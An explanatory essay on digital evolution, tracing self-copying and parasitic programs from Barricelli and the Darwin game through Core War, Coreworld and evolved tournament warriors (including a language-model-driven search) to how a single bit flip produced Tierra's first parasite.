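# Parasites and Replication Strategies in Digital Evolution: Core War, Tierra, Avida and Later Systems

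## How programs that copy themselves can evolve

Digital evolution is the study of computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for memory and computing time inside a simulated computer. Researchers call such programs digital organisms. In one system, Tierra, some programs lost the instructions for copying but survived by running those of their neighbours. Thomas Ray, the biologist who built Tierra at the University of Delaware, called these programs parasites. He had started the system with a single program that could only copy itself. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) reported that its descendants included parasites, organisms immune to parasites, organisms that drove the parasites extinct, and cheats that invaded the communities that followed.

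Ray wanted a second example of life to compare with life on Earth. Many biologists since then have wanted only an experiment they can repeat. When bacteria and viruses evolve together in a laboratory, the outcome can depend on the order in which mutations occur, so predicting it takes many runs, which are easier to do with digital organisms. In *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues (2013) make this case for Avida, a 1993 successor to Tierra that they describe as the most widely used system of its kind.

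### Programs, processors and virtual machines

A program is a list of instructions, such as "add one to this number" or "copy the contents of this cell into that one". The computer keeps the list in its memory, a long row of numbered cells, and a processor carries it out. An instruction pointer holds the number of the cell whose instruction comes next. In each cycle the processor fetches that instruction, decodes it, executes it and moves the pointer on by one cell. Some instructions, called jumps, send the pointer to a different cell instead.

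Instructions are stored in the same memory as data, so a program can read and copy its own instructions like any other data. The processor also runs whatever instructions the instruction pointer reaches, even if they belong to another program, unless the machine is designed to prevent this.

Tierra is a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software. It gives each organism its own simulated processor and divides the real processor's time among them in short slices. Ray used a virtual machine partly for safety. Self-copying programs that evolved in the code of real machines might become viruses that nobody could eradicate, whereas programs on a virtual machine are "nothing more than data" to the real computer, as harmless as a text file. His other reason, which he thought might make the safety question moot, was that ordinary machine code is so brittle that almost any random change to a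 working program breaks it. A simulated machine can have a language built to tolerate such changes.

### What natural selection needs

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument for natural selection to three principles: individuals in a population differ; different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates; and parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, describes this as perhaps the most commonly cited summary. Because the principles don't refer to genes or cells, or specify a mechanism of inheritance, Lewontin concluded that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability may evolve.

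For programs, it helps to list replication as a separate condition, making four conditions for evolution: replication, heredity, variation, and differences in reproduction. A ten-instruction toy program is enough to illustrate all four.

1. Set the length to 10.
2. Reserve that many free cells.
3. Copy one instruction into the reserved cells, starting with the first and moving on by one each time.
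4. If the number copied is still below the length, go back to instruction 3.
5. Give the copy a processor of its own, and go back to instruction 1.
6. Do nothing. (Instructions 7 to 10 are the same.)

When the program runs, it replicates by copying its ten instructions into new cells and starting a second processor on them. This gives it heredity, because the copy contains everything in the parent, including any errors. Mistakes in copying produce variation. Suppose a mistake makes one copy begin with "set the length to 8". That copy still has ten instructions, but its offspring will have only eight, and the two missing instructions did nothing.

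Each round of copying takes two steps per instruction plus three more, so the original needs 23 steps to make a copy and the variant needs 19. If there is one of each at the start and every program has a processor of the same speed, then after 437 steps the original line has doubled 19 times and the variant line 23 times, so the variant outnumbers the original by 16 to 1. This happens even while there is memory to spare. Lewontin similarly argued that two strains of bacteria with different division times undergo selection even when they have more broth than they can use. Once memory fills up and old programs have to make way for new ones, the faster line replaces the slower one.

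Further errors could shorten the program to 5 instructions, and selection would favour each step. Offspring with only 4 lack the instruction that starts a copy running, so the line dies out. A program that has to do all its own work therefore needs at least 5 instructions.

### Imposed and implicit selection

Short programs became common in the toy system because they left more copies, without any rule that favored them. This is implicit selection. Under imposed selection, an experimenter writes a score or a rule, and the simulator keeps and copies whatever does well by it, much as a breeder chooses which dogs to mate. The computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis used imposed selection in *Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (1990) to evolve sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order. He wanted the networks to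 be as small as possible. He then deliberately added a second evolving population, which he called parasites, to stop the first from settling on mediocre solutions.

Ray thought that imposed selection could never be as creative as natural selection. He objected that in most evolutionary simulations the simulator does the copying, and the organisms are "not free to invent their own fitness functions" (the rules that determine what counts as success). He argued that organisms with that freedom would find ways to exploit each other that no programmer would think of.

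The contrast is real but less sharp than Ray suggested. Avida combines both kinds of selection. Its organisms copy themselves, and the experimenters give extra processor time to those that perform chosen calculations. Tierra gives no such rewards, and Fortuna and colleagues describe rapid self-replication as its only selective pressure. Yet Ray still had to decide how to divide processor time. He noted that selection favours small organisms if every organism gets an equal slice, ignores size if the slice grows in proportion to length, and favours large organisms if it grows faster than that. In the toy system, a rule that gave the original 23 steps for every 19 given to the variant would cancel the variant's advantage. Tierra also removes organisms from a full memory roughly in order of age, and sooner when their instructions cause errors. Implicit selection therefore needs no scorer, but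 what it favours can depend on how the designers set up the system.

### Parasites, hosts and hyperparasites

In biology a parasite lives on or in another organism, its host, and benefits at the host's expense. A hyperparasite is a parasite of a parasite, such as a wasp whose larvae feed on the larvae of other parasitic wasps.

A digital organism can use another's instructions or its processor time. Tierra's parasites use the instructions. The toy program could not shrink below five instructions because it had to contain all the code it ran, but a program whose instruction pointer can move into a neighbour's code does not have that limit. The host keeps its own processor time and is harmed only because the parasite, being shorter, copies itself faster and competes for the same memory. In Avida, parasites run inside their hosts and use up the hosts' processor time. This harms the hosts directly,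 so any host that can resist infection benefits immediately.

A hyperparasite in Tierra is an organism that can reproduce unaided but also captures the processor of any parasite that runs its code, so that the parasite's processor then makes copies of the hyperparasite. The University of Delaware's Messenger compared this to a neighbour rerouting your electric lines to the house next door while you keep paying the bill. The biological term fits loosely, since a hyperparasitic wasp needs its victims and Tierra's hyperparasite does not. Authors also differ in how they use other terms. Fortuna and colleagues call Tierra's parasites "cheaters", a word Ray kept for organisms that exploit groups of cooperating hyperparasites.

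### Three senses of "undesigned"

Ray's parasites were a surprise that nobody had programmed. Calling them undesigned is imprecise, because the word can mean at least three things, and a system may be undesigned in one sense but not in the others.

It can mean that no programmer wrote the behaviour, and that the instructions producing it came from copying errors and selection. Tierra's parasites and the networks that Hillis evolved both fit this meaning.

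Tierra has no rule or instruction for infecting a neighbour. Ray gave each organism sole permission to write in its own memory but let all of them read and run one another's code, and parasitism arose from those general permissions. He wrote that the operating system and the instruction set determine which interactions are possible. In Avida, by contrast, the experimenters wrote the infection rule themselves. In the version that Fortuna and colleagues describe, a parasite can enter a host if both perform at least one of the same calculations. The calculations that hosts and parasites perform evolve, and so does the pattern of which parasites can infect which hosts.

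It can also mean that selection is implicit, with nobody setting the criterion of success. Hillis's networks don't fit this definition. Tierra does, subject to the reservations about time slices and clearing, and Avida partly does.

### Von Neumann, Barricelli and the game of Darwin

Well before Tierra, the mathematician John von Neumann showed how a machine could reproduce itself. His design used a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell changes its state by a fixed rule that depends on its neighbours. Its central part was a universal constructor, a pattern that could build other patterns, as well as copies of itself, from descriptions. Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* that von Neumann engineered a single replicator. Nils Aall Barricelli, who worked in von Neumann's group in Princeton,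 tried to get replicators to form on their own. In *Digital Genesis*, Taylor, Dorin and Korb date the first substantial experiments with evolution on a computer to his work there between 1953 and 1956. His first paper on this work appeared in Italian in 1954, but a widely available English version, *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes*, did not come out until October 2026.

Barricelli's organisms were patterns of whole numbers in a row of squares, and each new row was a new generation. In his simplest scheme, a number copied itself to the right or left by a distance equal to its value, and collisions between numbers produced new numbers. All four conditions held, but Barricelli observed in *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* that the numbers would never become anything more complex than numbers, however many mutations occurred. He concluded that Darwin's principle needed a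 supplement and proposed symbiosis, the joining of simple replicators into larger ones.

So Barricelli changed the rule to make numbers depend on each other. A number now left a copy only if it moved to a square directly below a different number, which set the copy's distance from the first number's old position. For example, if a 5 is in square 10 and a −3 is in square 15, the 5 moves to square 15 of the next row, directly below the −3, and leaves another 5 in square 7, three squares to the left of where it began. Under this rule the numbers soon settled into repeating groups that reproduced as wholes. Barricelli ran rows of 512 numbers on the Princeton computer for more than 5,000 generations. When he matched an organism from generation 5,000 against a relative from generation 1,800, the later one took over the whole row in under thirty generations.

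Parasites also appeared in Barricelli's experiments. One group, made up of 1, −2, 1, 1, −2 and an empty square, lost its numbers one by one when alone, but next to the pair 1, −1 it reproduced normally and gradually destroyed the pair. Barricelli counted parasitism among the main difficulties of his experiments, because a run would often end with a parasite wiping out its host species and then dying out itself. He published this in 1962, nearly thirty years before Ray's paper, so Fortuna and colleagues are mistaken when they call Tierra's parasites the first ecological interaction to evolve in artificial life software. The precedent is inexact, because Barricelli's numbers contained no copying code that a parasite could borrow and he had written mutual dependence into the rule for reproduction. Still, the parasite arose without anyone designing it or setting a criterion of success. He did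 set one in later experiments, where two organisms competing for the same place played a simple game and only the winner could reproduce.

Darwin was a game played at Bell Laboratories in August 1961. Victor Vyssotsky thought of it, and Douglas McIlroy programmed its umpire the same night. Players wrote programs to fight in an arena of about 10,000 memory cells on an IBM 7090. A program could call the umpire to identify a cell's occupant, kill the occupant, or claim free space for a copy of itself. Each species could protect up to twenty of its cells, and a program that probed a protected cell lost control to the program it was attacking. The last species left won. Between rounds the players read each other's code and improved their own, so the variation in the programs came from people.

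One program came closer to evolving than the rest. Bell Laboratories' *Darwin, a Game of Survival of the Fittest among Programs*, a transcript of a 1971 letter by the game's inventors, describes the 44-cell entry with which Robert Morris ended the contest. When it found an enemy, it probed a small number of cells in from the enemy's edge. It used the same number on its next victim if the probe succeeded, and changed the number the next time it had control if the probe hit a protected cell. New copies started with a number that had worked. The number varied, passed from parent to offspring and affected survival, while the rest of the program stayed as Morris had written it. No other player found a way to beat it, and the game lapsed until 1984, when A. K. Dewdney described an updated version in *Scientific American* under the name Core Wars.

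## Core War: fighting programs written by people and by search

A. K. Dewdney, a computer scientist at the University of Western Ontario, published Core War in May 1984. In the game, two programs share one memory, and each tries to make the other stop running. Dewdney got the idea from a story about a self-copying program, Creeper, that clogged a company's network until someone wrote a second program, Reaper, to destroy it. He decided that he could make something like this happen even if the story was false, and he built the game with David Jones, a student in his department. He concluded that the story was a garbled account of the earlier game Darwin and a Xerox program called Worm. He did not know that Bob Thomas had written a real Creeper at the company BBN.

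In Darwin, a program killed another by calling the umpire, but Core War has no instruction for killing. A program can only change what is in memory, and its enemy dies if it tries to execute a changed cell that no longer holds a valid instruction.

### The rules

The memory, or core, is a ring of 8,000 cells, so the last cell is next to the first. Each cell holds one instruction in Redcode, a small language that Dewdney devised for the game. Every address in Redcode is relative to the instruction that uses it, such as "100 cells ahead of here", so a program cannot determine its own position in the ring, and neither program is given the other's location. A simulator called MARS loads the two programs at random positions at least 1,000 cells apart, then alternates between them, running one instruction at a time.

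A cell can also hold a data statement, DAT, which stores a number and cannot run. A program loses when its instruction pointer reaches a DAT. The simplest attack is therefore to use the copying instruction, MOV, to put a DAT containing zero in a distant cell. If it replaces an enemy instruction, the enemy loses when its pointer next reaches that cell. If both programs are still running at the time limit, the battle is a draw.

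At first each program had only one instruction pointer. In March 1985, in his second column on the game, *A Core War bestiary of viruses, worms and other threats*, Dewdney added an instruction called SPL, for "split", which gives a program another pointer. From then on a program lost only when all its pointers had died. Each side still runs one instruction per turn however many pointers it has, so a program with 1,000 pointers runs each of them once every 1,000 turns. Dewdney had considered running every pointer in every round, but thought this would reward unlimited multiplication and leave little room for cleverness. As with Ray's time slices in Tierra, the rule for sharing processor time determined how much a program could gain by multiplying.

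### From the Imp to the vampire

The shortest Core War program, Imp, is the single instruction MOV 0 1, which means "copy this cell into the next one". The pointer then moves to the next cell, so the copy runs next. Imp goes round the ring at one cell per turn, leaving a trail of copies. It drops no zeros, so it rarely kills anything. But if it passes through an enemy, it overwrites the enemy's code with its own. When the enemy's pointer jumps back into the overwritten cells, the enemy becomes a second Imp following the first, and the battle ends in a draw. Two instructions are enough to defend against Imp. The first puts a zero in the cell just before itself, and the second jumps back to the first.

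Dwarf is a bomber. It takes up four cells:

```
cell 1   DAT -1        a number that sets the target
cell 2   ADD #5 -1     add 5 to that number
cell 3   MOV #0 @-2    put a zero in the target cell
cell 4   JMP -2        go back to cell 2
```

On the first pass the number rises from −1 to 4, so the first zero lands four places after cell 1, on cell 5. The next ones land on cells 10, 15 and 20. Because 8,000 is a multiple of 5, the zeros fall on the same cells on every circuit, and Dwarf never hits itself, since it fits between two of them. Any program that stays still and has more than four instructions will eventually be hit. A full circuit takes 1,600 zeros at three instructions each, or 4,800 of Dwarf's turns. When two Dwarfs fight, each wins 30% of the time and the rest are draws.

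A replicator survives by making many copies of itself. Chip Wendell's replicator MICE won the first international tournament, which had 31 entries and was held at the Computer Museum in Boston in 1986. Dewdney described the program in *A program called MICE nibbles its way to victory* in January 1987. MICE has eight instructions, two of which form a loop that copies the program, last instruction first, to a location about 833 cells further on. An SPL instruction then starts the copy running while the parent begins again. Each copy checks whether its own first cell still contains a zero. If the cell has been overwritten with another value, the copy runs a data statement and dies, so that an Imp cannot take over its pointer.

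In the final, MICE met CHANG1, which dropped zeros at intervals of 16 cells and released a stream of Imps. All four of their battles were draws. In one, a copy of MICE landed on CHANG1's main program and destroyed it, but the Imps already released kept CHANG1 running until time ran out. MICE won the title by beating the third finalist, another of Wendell's programs. MICE reproduces much as the ten-instruction toy program did, but MARS makes no copying errors. All copies of MICE are therefore identical unless an enemy damages them, so MICE cannot evolve during a battle.

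A scanner searches for enemy code before it attacks. It typically compares pairs of distant cells and attacks where two differ, since a program has probably written there. Many scanners first drop SPL instructions that split to themselves. An enemy pointer that runs into one produces more pointers that do nothing but split. These all share the enemy's turns, so its useful work nearly stops. The scanner can then clear the core with data statements. This works well against replicators, which can survive losing many copies to random bombing. But scanners are longer and more fragile than bombers, and they waste time on decoys, including the bombs that a bomber scatters. Players call replicators, scanners and bombers paper, scissors and stone, because each tends to do well against one of the others and badly against the third.

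The vampire, as this type of program is now called, began as a suggestion to Dewdney from a reader, John McLean of Washington. A vampire scatters jump instructions around the core. An enemy pointer that runs one of them jumps into a section of the vampire's code called the pit, and then carries out the vampire's instructions. The pit may make the pointer split endlessly, for example, or overwrite its own side's code. The method is slow, since the captured pointer needs an extra turn to reach the pit, and risky, since every scattered jump leads back to the vampire. McLean thought of it six years before Ray described hyperparasites in Tierra, which also capture other programs' processors. However, a vampire need not use the captured pointer to reproduce, so it is not necessarily a parasite in the sense used for digital organisms.

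People designed all of these strategies. They show that one program can overwrite another that shares its memory, or take over its processor, even in a language with no instruction for attacking. But they are poor evidence of what evolution would find, because a player can read a rival's program, plan a reply and write eight instructions that are useless until all eight are in place. Random copying errors would hardly ever produce such a sequence.

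### Coreworld: a noisy core without players

Steen Rasmussen, a physicist then working in Denmark and at Los Alamos, turned Core War into an experiment on evolution by removing the players and the scoring and adding noise. In *Core-Evolution*, Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues (1989) called their simulator VENUS to contrast it with MARS, and the work became known as Coreworld. They filled a ring of 3,584 cells with random instructions. Each time a MOV instruction copied something, the copy had a chance of changing into a random instruction. New instruction pointers appeared at random places to keep the core active, up to a limit of 220. Running an instruction used up a local resource, which came back slowly in settings the researchers called deserts and quickly in those they called jungles.

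Programs written by people soon died out in this core, including some designed for Core War, because nearly any change to an instruction broke them. Rasmussen and colleagues still got organised code, most strikingly when they started a jungle with a copy of MICE. MICE multiplied first. Copying errors then broke most of its descendants but left some with a loop that copied one instruction over and over, filling whole stretches of the core. Finally, in some runs, a mixture of MOV and SPL took over. The MOV instructions copied other MOVs and SPLs, while the SPLs kept both kinds supplied with pointers. In one run of about 100,000 updates, the mixture grew to more than 800 of each instruction and occupied over a third of the core. Noise could not easily destroy it, because no single instruction mattered much.

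Nobody wrote the mixture and no score favoured it, so it was undesigned in two of the senses that apply to Tierra's parasites. It is less clear whether it evolved by natural selection. It spread by converting whatever it met and did not produce offspring that resembled it in detail, so any heredity was in the kinds of instruction, not their order. Rasmussen and colleagues compared it to a network of chemicals that help to make one another. Chance also strongly affected how runs ended. Another run ended with 2,859 comparison instructions, and another with 1,323 additions and little activity of any kind, apparently because the loops had happened to copy those instructions.

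The outcome also depended on the seed. In one jungle without MICE, 212 of the 220 pointers ended up stuck on single instructions that jumped to themselves. The researchers acknowledged that they had partly designed the first stage and that the process stalled after three transitions, so they didn't claim open-ended evolution. They blamed much of this on the language's brittleness, the problem Ray tried to solve in Tierra, where he adapted the idea of programs fighting over a shared memory.

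### Warriors bred for tournaments

Other researchers kept the tournament but used search to write the contestants, which players call warriors. In genetic programming, a computer scores each program in a population and makes the next generation by altering and recombining those that score well. For Core War the score comes from battles, so this is imposed selection. Early work concentrated on which search methods worked best. *The Garden* (Andersen, 2001) compared ways of seeding, mutating and evaluating warriors, using thousands of them over hundreds of generations. *On The Evolution of Corewar Warriors* (Corno, Sanchez and Squillero, 2004), from the Politecnico di Torino, tested new techniques, including a different way of moving programs between separate populations, and found that all of them beat an earlier approach.

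The Turin group's search program, MicroGP, later beat human players. Its main success was on a "hill", an ongoing internet contest in which each new warrior fights those already on a list and the weakest drops off. Corno, Sanchez Sanchez and Squillero reported in *Evolving Assembly Programs* that their warrior White Noise became champion of the hardest and most active hill for "tiny" programs in August 2004, the first machine-made warrior to do so. It stayed there for nine months and defeated more than 70 challengers written by people, even though its code was public and anyone could study it for weaknesses. In May 2005 it ranked 25th among the longest-surviving warriors on that hill, the only evolved warrior on the list.

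This is strong evidence that search can find effective fighting programs, at least short ones, since tiny warriors have at most 20 instructions. It is weaker evidence about what search can find from nothing, because Corno and colleagues had enabled MicroGP to absorb existing code. MicroGP had similar results on the "nano" hill, where warriors have at most five instructions. Sanchez Sanchez, Schillaci and Squillero (2006) report in *Evolving Warriors for the Nano Core* that it independently arrived at the structure of the reigning champion and also produced a self-modifying warrior with an entirely new strategy. With so few instructions to arrange, it isn't very surprising that a player and a search program found the same design.

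Maliukov, Weiss and colleagues did start from scratch in *Evolving Assembly Code in an Adversarial Environment* (2024). They bred assembly programs for CodeGuru, another contest in shared memory, using only a grammar of the language to build them. They scored the programs against past winners written by people, and the evolved programs found weaknesses in those winners. Evolution did much worse on Core War's full-size core, where warriors can have up to 100 instructions.

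### Digital Red Queen

In January 2026, researchers at the company Sakana AI and at MIT tried a different source of mutations. Their system, *Digital Red Queen*, used a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and code, to write and edit warriors. It is named after a hypothesis in biology that a species must keep adapting just to hold its place, because its competitors are adapting too. The language model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2025; larger models did no better in preliminary trials. It was given a description of Core War, a Redcode manual and some example programs, then prompted either to write a new warrior or to try to improve an existing one. Random mutations usually ruin a Redcode program, but the model could change several instructions together in ways that still made sense.

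Each run begins with one warrior. In the first round the system searches for a second warrior that can beat it, and in each later round for one that does well against the initial warrior and all previous champions. Champions never change once they are found, unlike in the usual form of coevolution, where both sides keep adapting.

Each round searches with an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which sorts warriors into a grid by how many instruction pointers they create and how many memory cells they use, and keeps only the best warrior found so far in each square. At each step it picks a stored warrior at random, has the model edit it, runs the battles, and puts the edited version in the matching square if that square is empty or holds a worse warrior. A mediocre replicator can thus survive while bombers do better elsewhere in the grid, and may later lead to a good one. When the researchers replaced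 the grid with a single square, performance fell, especially in later rounds.

Scoring rewards both survival and early kills. At each time step, the surviving warriors split a fixed number of points equally, and the total for a battle is one point per contestant. If two warriors both last the full 80,000 steps, they get one point each. If one kills the other after 20,000 steps, they split the first quarter of the two points and the survivor takes the rest, ending with 1.75 points to its victim's 0.25. The researchers averaged each result over 20 battles from random starting positions.

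They first ran a single round against each of 294 warriors written by people, with 1,000 steps of search for each.

| Warriors tested | Result against the 294 human warriors |
|---|---|
| One written by the model without any search | Beat 1.7% on average |
| The best of eight written without search, choosing the best for each opponent | Beat 22.1% |
| All the evolved warriors, choosing the best for each opponent | Beat 89.1%; beat or tied 96.3% |
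| One evolved warrior | Beat or tied 27.9% on average |

The 96.3% is the share of human warriors that at least one specialist in the whole collection beat or tied. A typical specialist lost to nearly three-quarters of the human warriors, so it had mostly learned to handle the one it was evolved against. The gain over the unaided model is also hard to measure exactly, because the 1.7% leaves out ties while the 27.9% includes them, and the evolved warriors came from far more attempts than the eight samples.

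The second experiment tested whether a growing list of opponents would produce better all-round warriors. The researchers ran the system for many rounds, starting from each of 96 human warriors, and tested the champions against 317 human warriors not used in the search. The share that the champions beat or tied rose, on average, from round to round. One of the best champions beat 80% of the human warriors. Across all the runs, the most successful warriors tended to create many pointers and use little memory, while those with few pointers did better if they spread out.

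Over the rounds, the champions of the 96 runs also became more alike in behaviour, but not in code. The researchers measured a champion's behaviour by its scores against each of the 317 human-written opponents. To compare code, they used a second model that turns a program's text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar numbers. These numbers capture something relevant to performance, since a simple formula based on them could account for about 45% of the variation in how well warriors did against the human-written set.

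Sakana AI compares this with convergent evolution, in which unrelated species arrive at similar traits, such as eyes, by different genetic routes. The effect was weak, didn't appear in every run, and showed up only when the researchers pooled many of them. Their fitted curve implies that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. They also found that change slowed within each run, but this is partly a result of the method, because adding a tenth opponent alters the task less than adding a second. All 96 runs got their mutations from the same model, whose biases may have pushed them in the same direction along with the demands of the game. Separating the two influences would take runs with a different source of mutations.

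The result on cycles is clearer. A cycle is a set of three warriors in which the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. The runs contained many cycles when each round's search considered only the last champion, and 77% fewer when it considered up to ten earlier champions. This makes sense because a new warrior that beats the latest champion but has an old weakness will score badly if its opponents still include the champions that exploited that weakness.

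### What a tournament can show

Core War experiments are well suited to showing which tactics succeed against which opponents, and how the choice of opponents affects what a search finds. Researchers can run the same starting warriors and rules many times, which let them detect an effect too weak to see in any single run. In *Import AI 440*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, draws a larger conclusion from Digital Red Queen. He expects competition to drive a sustained evolution of AI systems and the software around them, alongside improvements made by people and by AI. The experiment supports one part of this, since warriors became more robust as their list of opponents grew. But those opponents stayed fixed once chosen, and the researchers decided what counted as winning. They suggest that letting many warriors adapt simultaneously would model real competition more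 closely.

One of the language model's champions combined a replicator with a bomber, two strategies that people had been writing since the 1980s. The model made its edits with a manual, examples and instructions to improve the program, so this result is weak evidence about whether random copying errors would ever produce the combination. White Noise is more informative about evolution without guidance, although MicroGP can absorb existing code.

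Imposed selection is the more serious limit for studying parasites. A replicator such as MICE may fill the core with copies, but in a tournament none of those copies passes to the next generation. Instead, the search algorithm selects warriors by score and copies them. A warrior that reproduced by running a rival's code would benefit only if doing so helped it survive the battle. A tournament can therefore favour programs that exploit each other, as vampires do, but it cannot show whether parasites would arise under implicit selection, as they did in Tierra.

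## Tierra: how one flipped bit produced a parasite

Programs in Tierra, unlike those in a tournament, last only by copying themselves. Ray first let the system run freely on the night of 3 January 1990, starting with one 80-instruction program he had written to test the simulator. Soon, 45-instruction programs appeared that could not copy themselves unaided. Changing a single bit of the original program is enough to produce them.

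### Why Ray simulated a computer

Ray originally meant to let self-copying programs evolve inside an ordinary personal computer. According to Levy's *Artificial life* (1992), Ray planned to use an isolated machine labelled "containment facility", with metal bars over its disk drive and serial port. Carelessness or sabotage could still have let the programs out. A year before Ray made these plans, a student's worm had spread across the internet without being able to evolve. Among Ray's programs, selection would have favoured whichever were hardest to remove.

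In October 1989 Ray took his plan to the artificial life researchers at Los Alamos. Two of them, Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer, suggested that he simulate an imaginary computer inside a real one, with a language that worked nowhere else.

Most of the group also warned him that computer code was too brittle to evolve, because almost any random change would break it. Ray (1993), in *How I created life in a virtual universe*, recalled that only Rasmussen, who was already running similar experiments, had full faith in the approach. Ray thought the same objection could be made to genes, since random mutations are almost always disastrous, a few make no difference and far fewer help, yet living things evolve. Simulating the computer let him design a language that random changes were less likely to break and move Tierra to new machines as old ones became obsolete.

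### A language that tolerates errors

Tierra's memory, called the soup, usually had about 60,000 cells, each holding one five-bit instruction. Each of the 32 possible five-bit patterns was a different instruction, so flipping any bit turned one valid instruction into another.

Ray put the size of Redcode, the language of Core War, at about 10<sup>11</sup> instructions, although early versions had only ten basic ones. Most of these come with one or two numbers, and he counted every combination because changing a number changes what the instruction does. A random change in Redcode is therefore much less likely than one in Tierra to produce something useful.

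Tierra's instructions contain no numbers, so a program that needs one has to build it in a register, a place in the processor that stores a single number. To make 4, for example, it sets a register to 0, flips the lowest bit to get 1, and shifts the bits left twice, doubling the number each time.

Jumps would normally need numbers too, to specify their destinations, but Tierra uses templates instead. These are sequences of two of the 32 instructions, which do nothing when they run and which Ray wrote as 0 and 1. When a jump is followed by the template 0001, the system searches outwards in both directions for the nearest 1110, its complement, and moves the instruction pointer to the end of it. Ray took the idea from proteins, which interact when their surfaces fit together, without any record of each other's position. Such a jump still reaches its target if the code in between has grown or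 shrunk.

Ray limited how far the system could search, generally to between 200 and 400 instructions. If the system finds no match within that distance, it records an error and ignores the jump. It treats other meaningless operations the same way, so a broken program cannot crash the machine.

These features worked at the first attempt, so it was unclear how much each one mattered. In *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray credited the small instruction set and the templates but acknowledged that he did not know which features were essential. Tierra therefore shows that a machine language can evolve, but gives only weak evidence about why Tierra's language did.

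### Memory, time and death

Each organism can write only to its own block of memory and a second block it reserves for an offspring, but it can read and run code anywhere. Ray compared this write protection to a cell membrane, and added it because programs in systems like Core War destroy each other on contact.

A part of the system called the slicer divides up processor time. The number of instructions in a turn is proportional to the organism's length raised to a power that the experimenter chooses. A power of 0 gives all organisms equal turns, and a power of 1 makes turns proportional to length.

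The reaper begins to kill organisms when they fill about 80% of the soup. Newborn organisms join the bottom of its queue, and it kills the one at the top. An organism that causes an error moves up one place, unless the one ahead of it has caused more errors. An organism can move down one place by successfully executing either of two instructions that are hard to carry out without an error. The reaper takes away a dead organism's processor and its claim to memory but leaves its code in the soup, where other organisms can run it until something overwrites it.

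Ray also made the machine unreliable. One bit flipped somewhere in the soup for about every 10,000 instructions that ran. Copying flipped additional bits, about one for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Even undamaged instructions sometimes gave a slightly wrong result, such as adding two instead of one.

### How the ancestor copies itself

Ray called his 80-instruction program the ancestor. It is a longer version of the ten-instruction toy program, except that it has to calculate its own length. Ray's listing numbers the instructions from 0 to 79.

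| Instructions | What they do |
|---|---|
| 0–3 | Template 1111, which marks the beginning |
| 4–22 | Find both ends and calculate the length |
| 23–26 | Template 1101, which marks the start of the reproduction loop |
| 27 | Reserve memory for an offspring |
| 28–32 | Call the copy procedure by searching for 1100 |
| 33 | Divide, giving the offspring its own processor |
| 34–38 | Jump back to 1101 to start another offspring |
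| 39 | Separate two templates |
| 40–43 | Template 1100, which marks the copy procedure |
| 44–74 | The copy procedure |
| 75–78 | Template 1110, which marks the end |
| 79 | Separate this organism from the next one |

The ancestor first searches backwards for 1111 to find its beginning, then forwards for 1110 to find its end. It adds one to the end address to include the separator at instruction 79, then subtracts the beginning address to get its length, 80. Next it reserves 80 cells and calls the copy procedure. A call is a jump that also stores a return address so the pointer can come back.

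The copy procedure uses three numbers from the processor's registers: the address to copy from, the address to copy to, and the number of instructions left to copy. It copies one instruction, lowers the count by one, advances both addresses by one cell, and repeats until the count is zero. Each repetition takes ten steps, four of which pass over do-nothing instructions. The pointer then returns to the part of the program that called the procedure, and the organism divides.

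When the parent divides, the offspring gets its own processor and the parent can no longer write to the offspring's memory. The parent then starts another offspring without measuring itself again, so the first takes 839 steps and each later one takes 813. After about 400,000 steps in total, some 375 adults and their unfinished offspring fill enough of the soup that the reaper starts removing programs.

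### The flip in instruction 42

A flipped bit replaces one instruction with another, so the program stays the same length. But the new instruction can change the length the program calculates for itself, and therefore the length of its offspring.

Instruction 42 is the third symbol in 1100, the template that marks the copy procedure. Flipping the instruction's lowest bit changes that symbol from 0 to 1, so the template becomes 1110, the same as the end marker.

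An organism born with this error finds its beginning as usual, but its forward search stops at the first 1110, which is now at instructions 40 to 43, just past the middle of the program. It then adds one for the separator, which includes instruction 44, so it calculates its length as 45 and reserves 45 cells.

It then searches for 1100 to call the copy procedure, but it no longer contains that template. The procedure's instructions are all still there, but nothing marks where they start. A full soup has about one adult for every 160 cells, so the search will usually find 1100 in a neighbour and send the pointer there. The mutant is therefore already using a neighbour's code while it is still 80 instructions long. Ray's account omits this step, but it follows from his listing.

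The neighbour's procedure copies the mutant because the mutant's processor is running it. That processor's registers hold the mutant's address, the address of the cells it has reserved, and the number 45, so the procedure copies instructions 0 to 44 of the mutant. The return address is also stored in the mutant's processor, so the pointer then returns to the mutant, which divides. Hyperparasites later evolved a copy procedure that did not send the pointer back.

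Ray named the 45-instruction offspring 0045aaa. It has no copy procedure, but the flip that made its parent underestimate its own length left the end marker in the right place for the offspring, so 0045aaa measures itself correctly. Like its parent, the parasite calls a neighbour's copy procedure, and it produces another 0045aaa.

Losing the 1100 template along with the copy procedure also helped 0045aaa. If the error had instead changed instruction 48, inside the procedure, it would have created an end marker at instructions 47 to 50 and, by the same calculation, an offspring of 52 instructions. That offspring would have kept 1100 but only the first few instructions of the procedure, so its calls would have led to this useless fragment and its pointer would have run off the end of its own code. Because 0045aaa lacks 1100, its search continues until it reaches a complete procedure in another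 organism.

### How Ray could tell it was a parasite

On the first night, Ray watched a bar chart of the organisms in the soup. Levy reports that the ancestor's descendants dominated at first, then programs of 79 instructions overtook them, followed by shorter ones. A bar for programs of 45 instructions began to grow near the bottom of the screen and soon matched the longest bar. After that, whenever one of the two grew, the other shrank.

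Ray thought at the time that a program probably needed at least sixty-odd instructions to copy itself, but a later run produced a self-sufficient program with only 22. Length alone therefore could not show that the newcomers were parasites, but experiments with 0045aaa did. It could not reproduce in a soup by itself. When Ray put it in with the ancestor, the two coexisted indefinitely, and their numbers rose and fell in a stable cycle.

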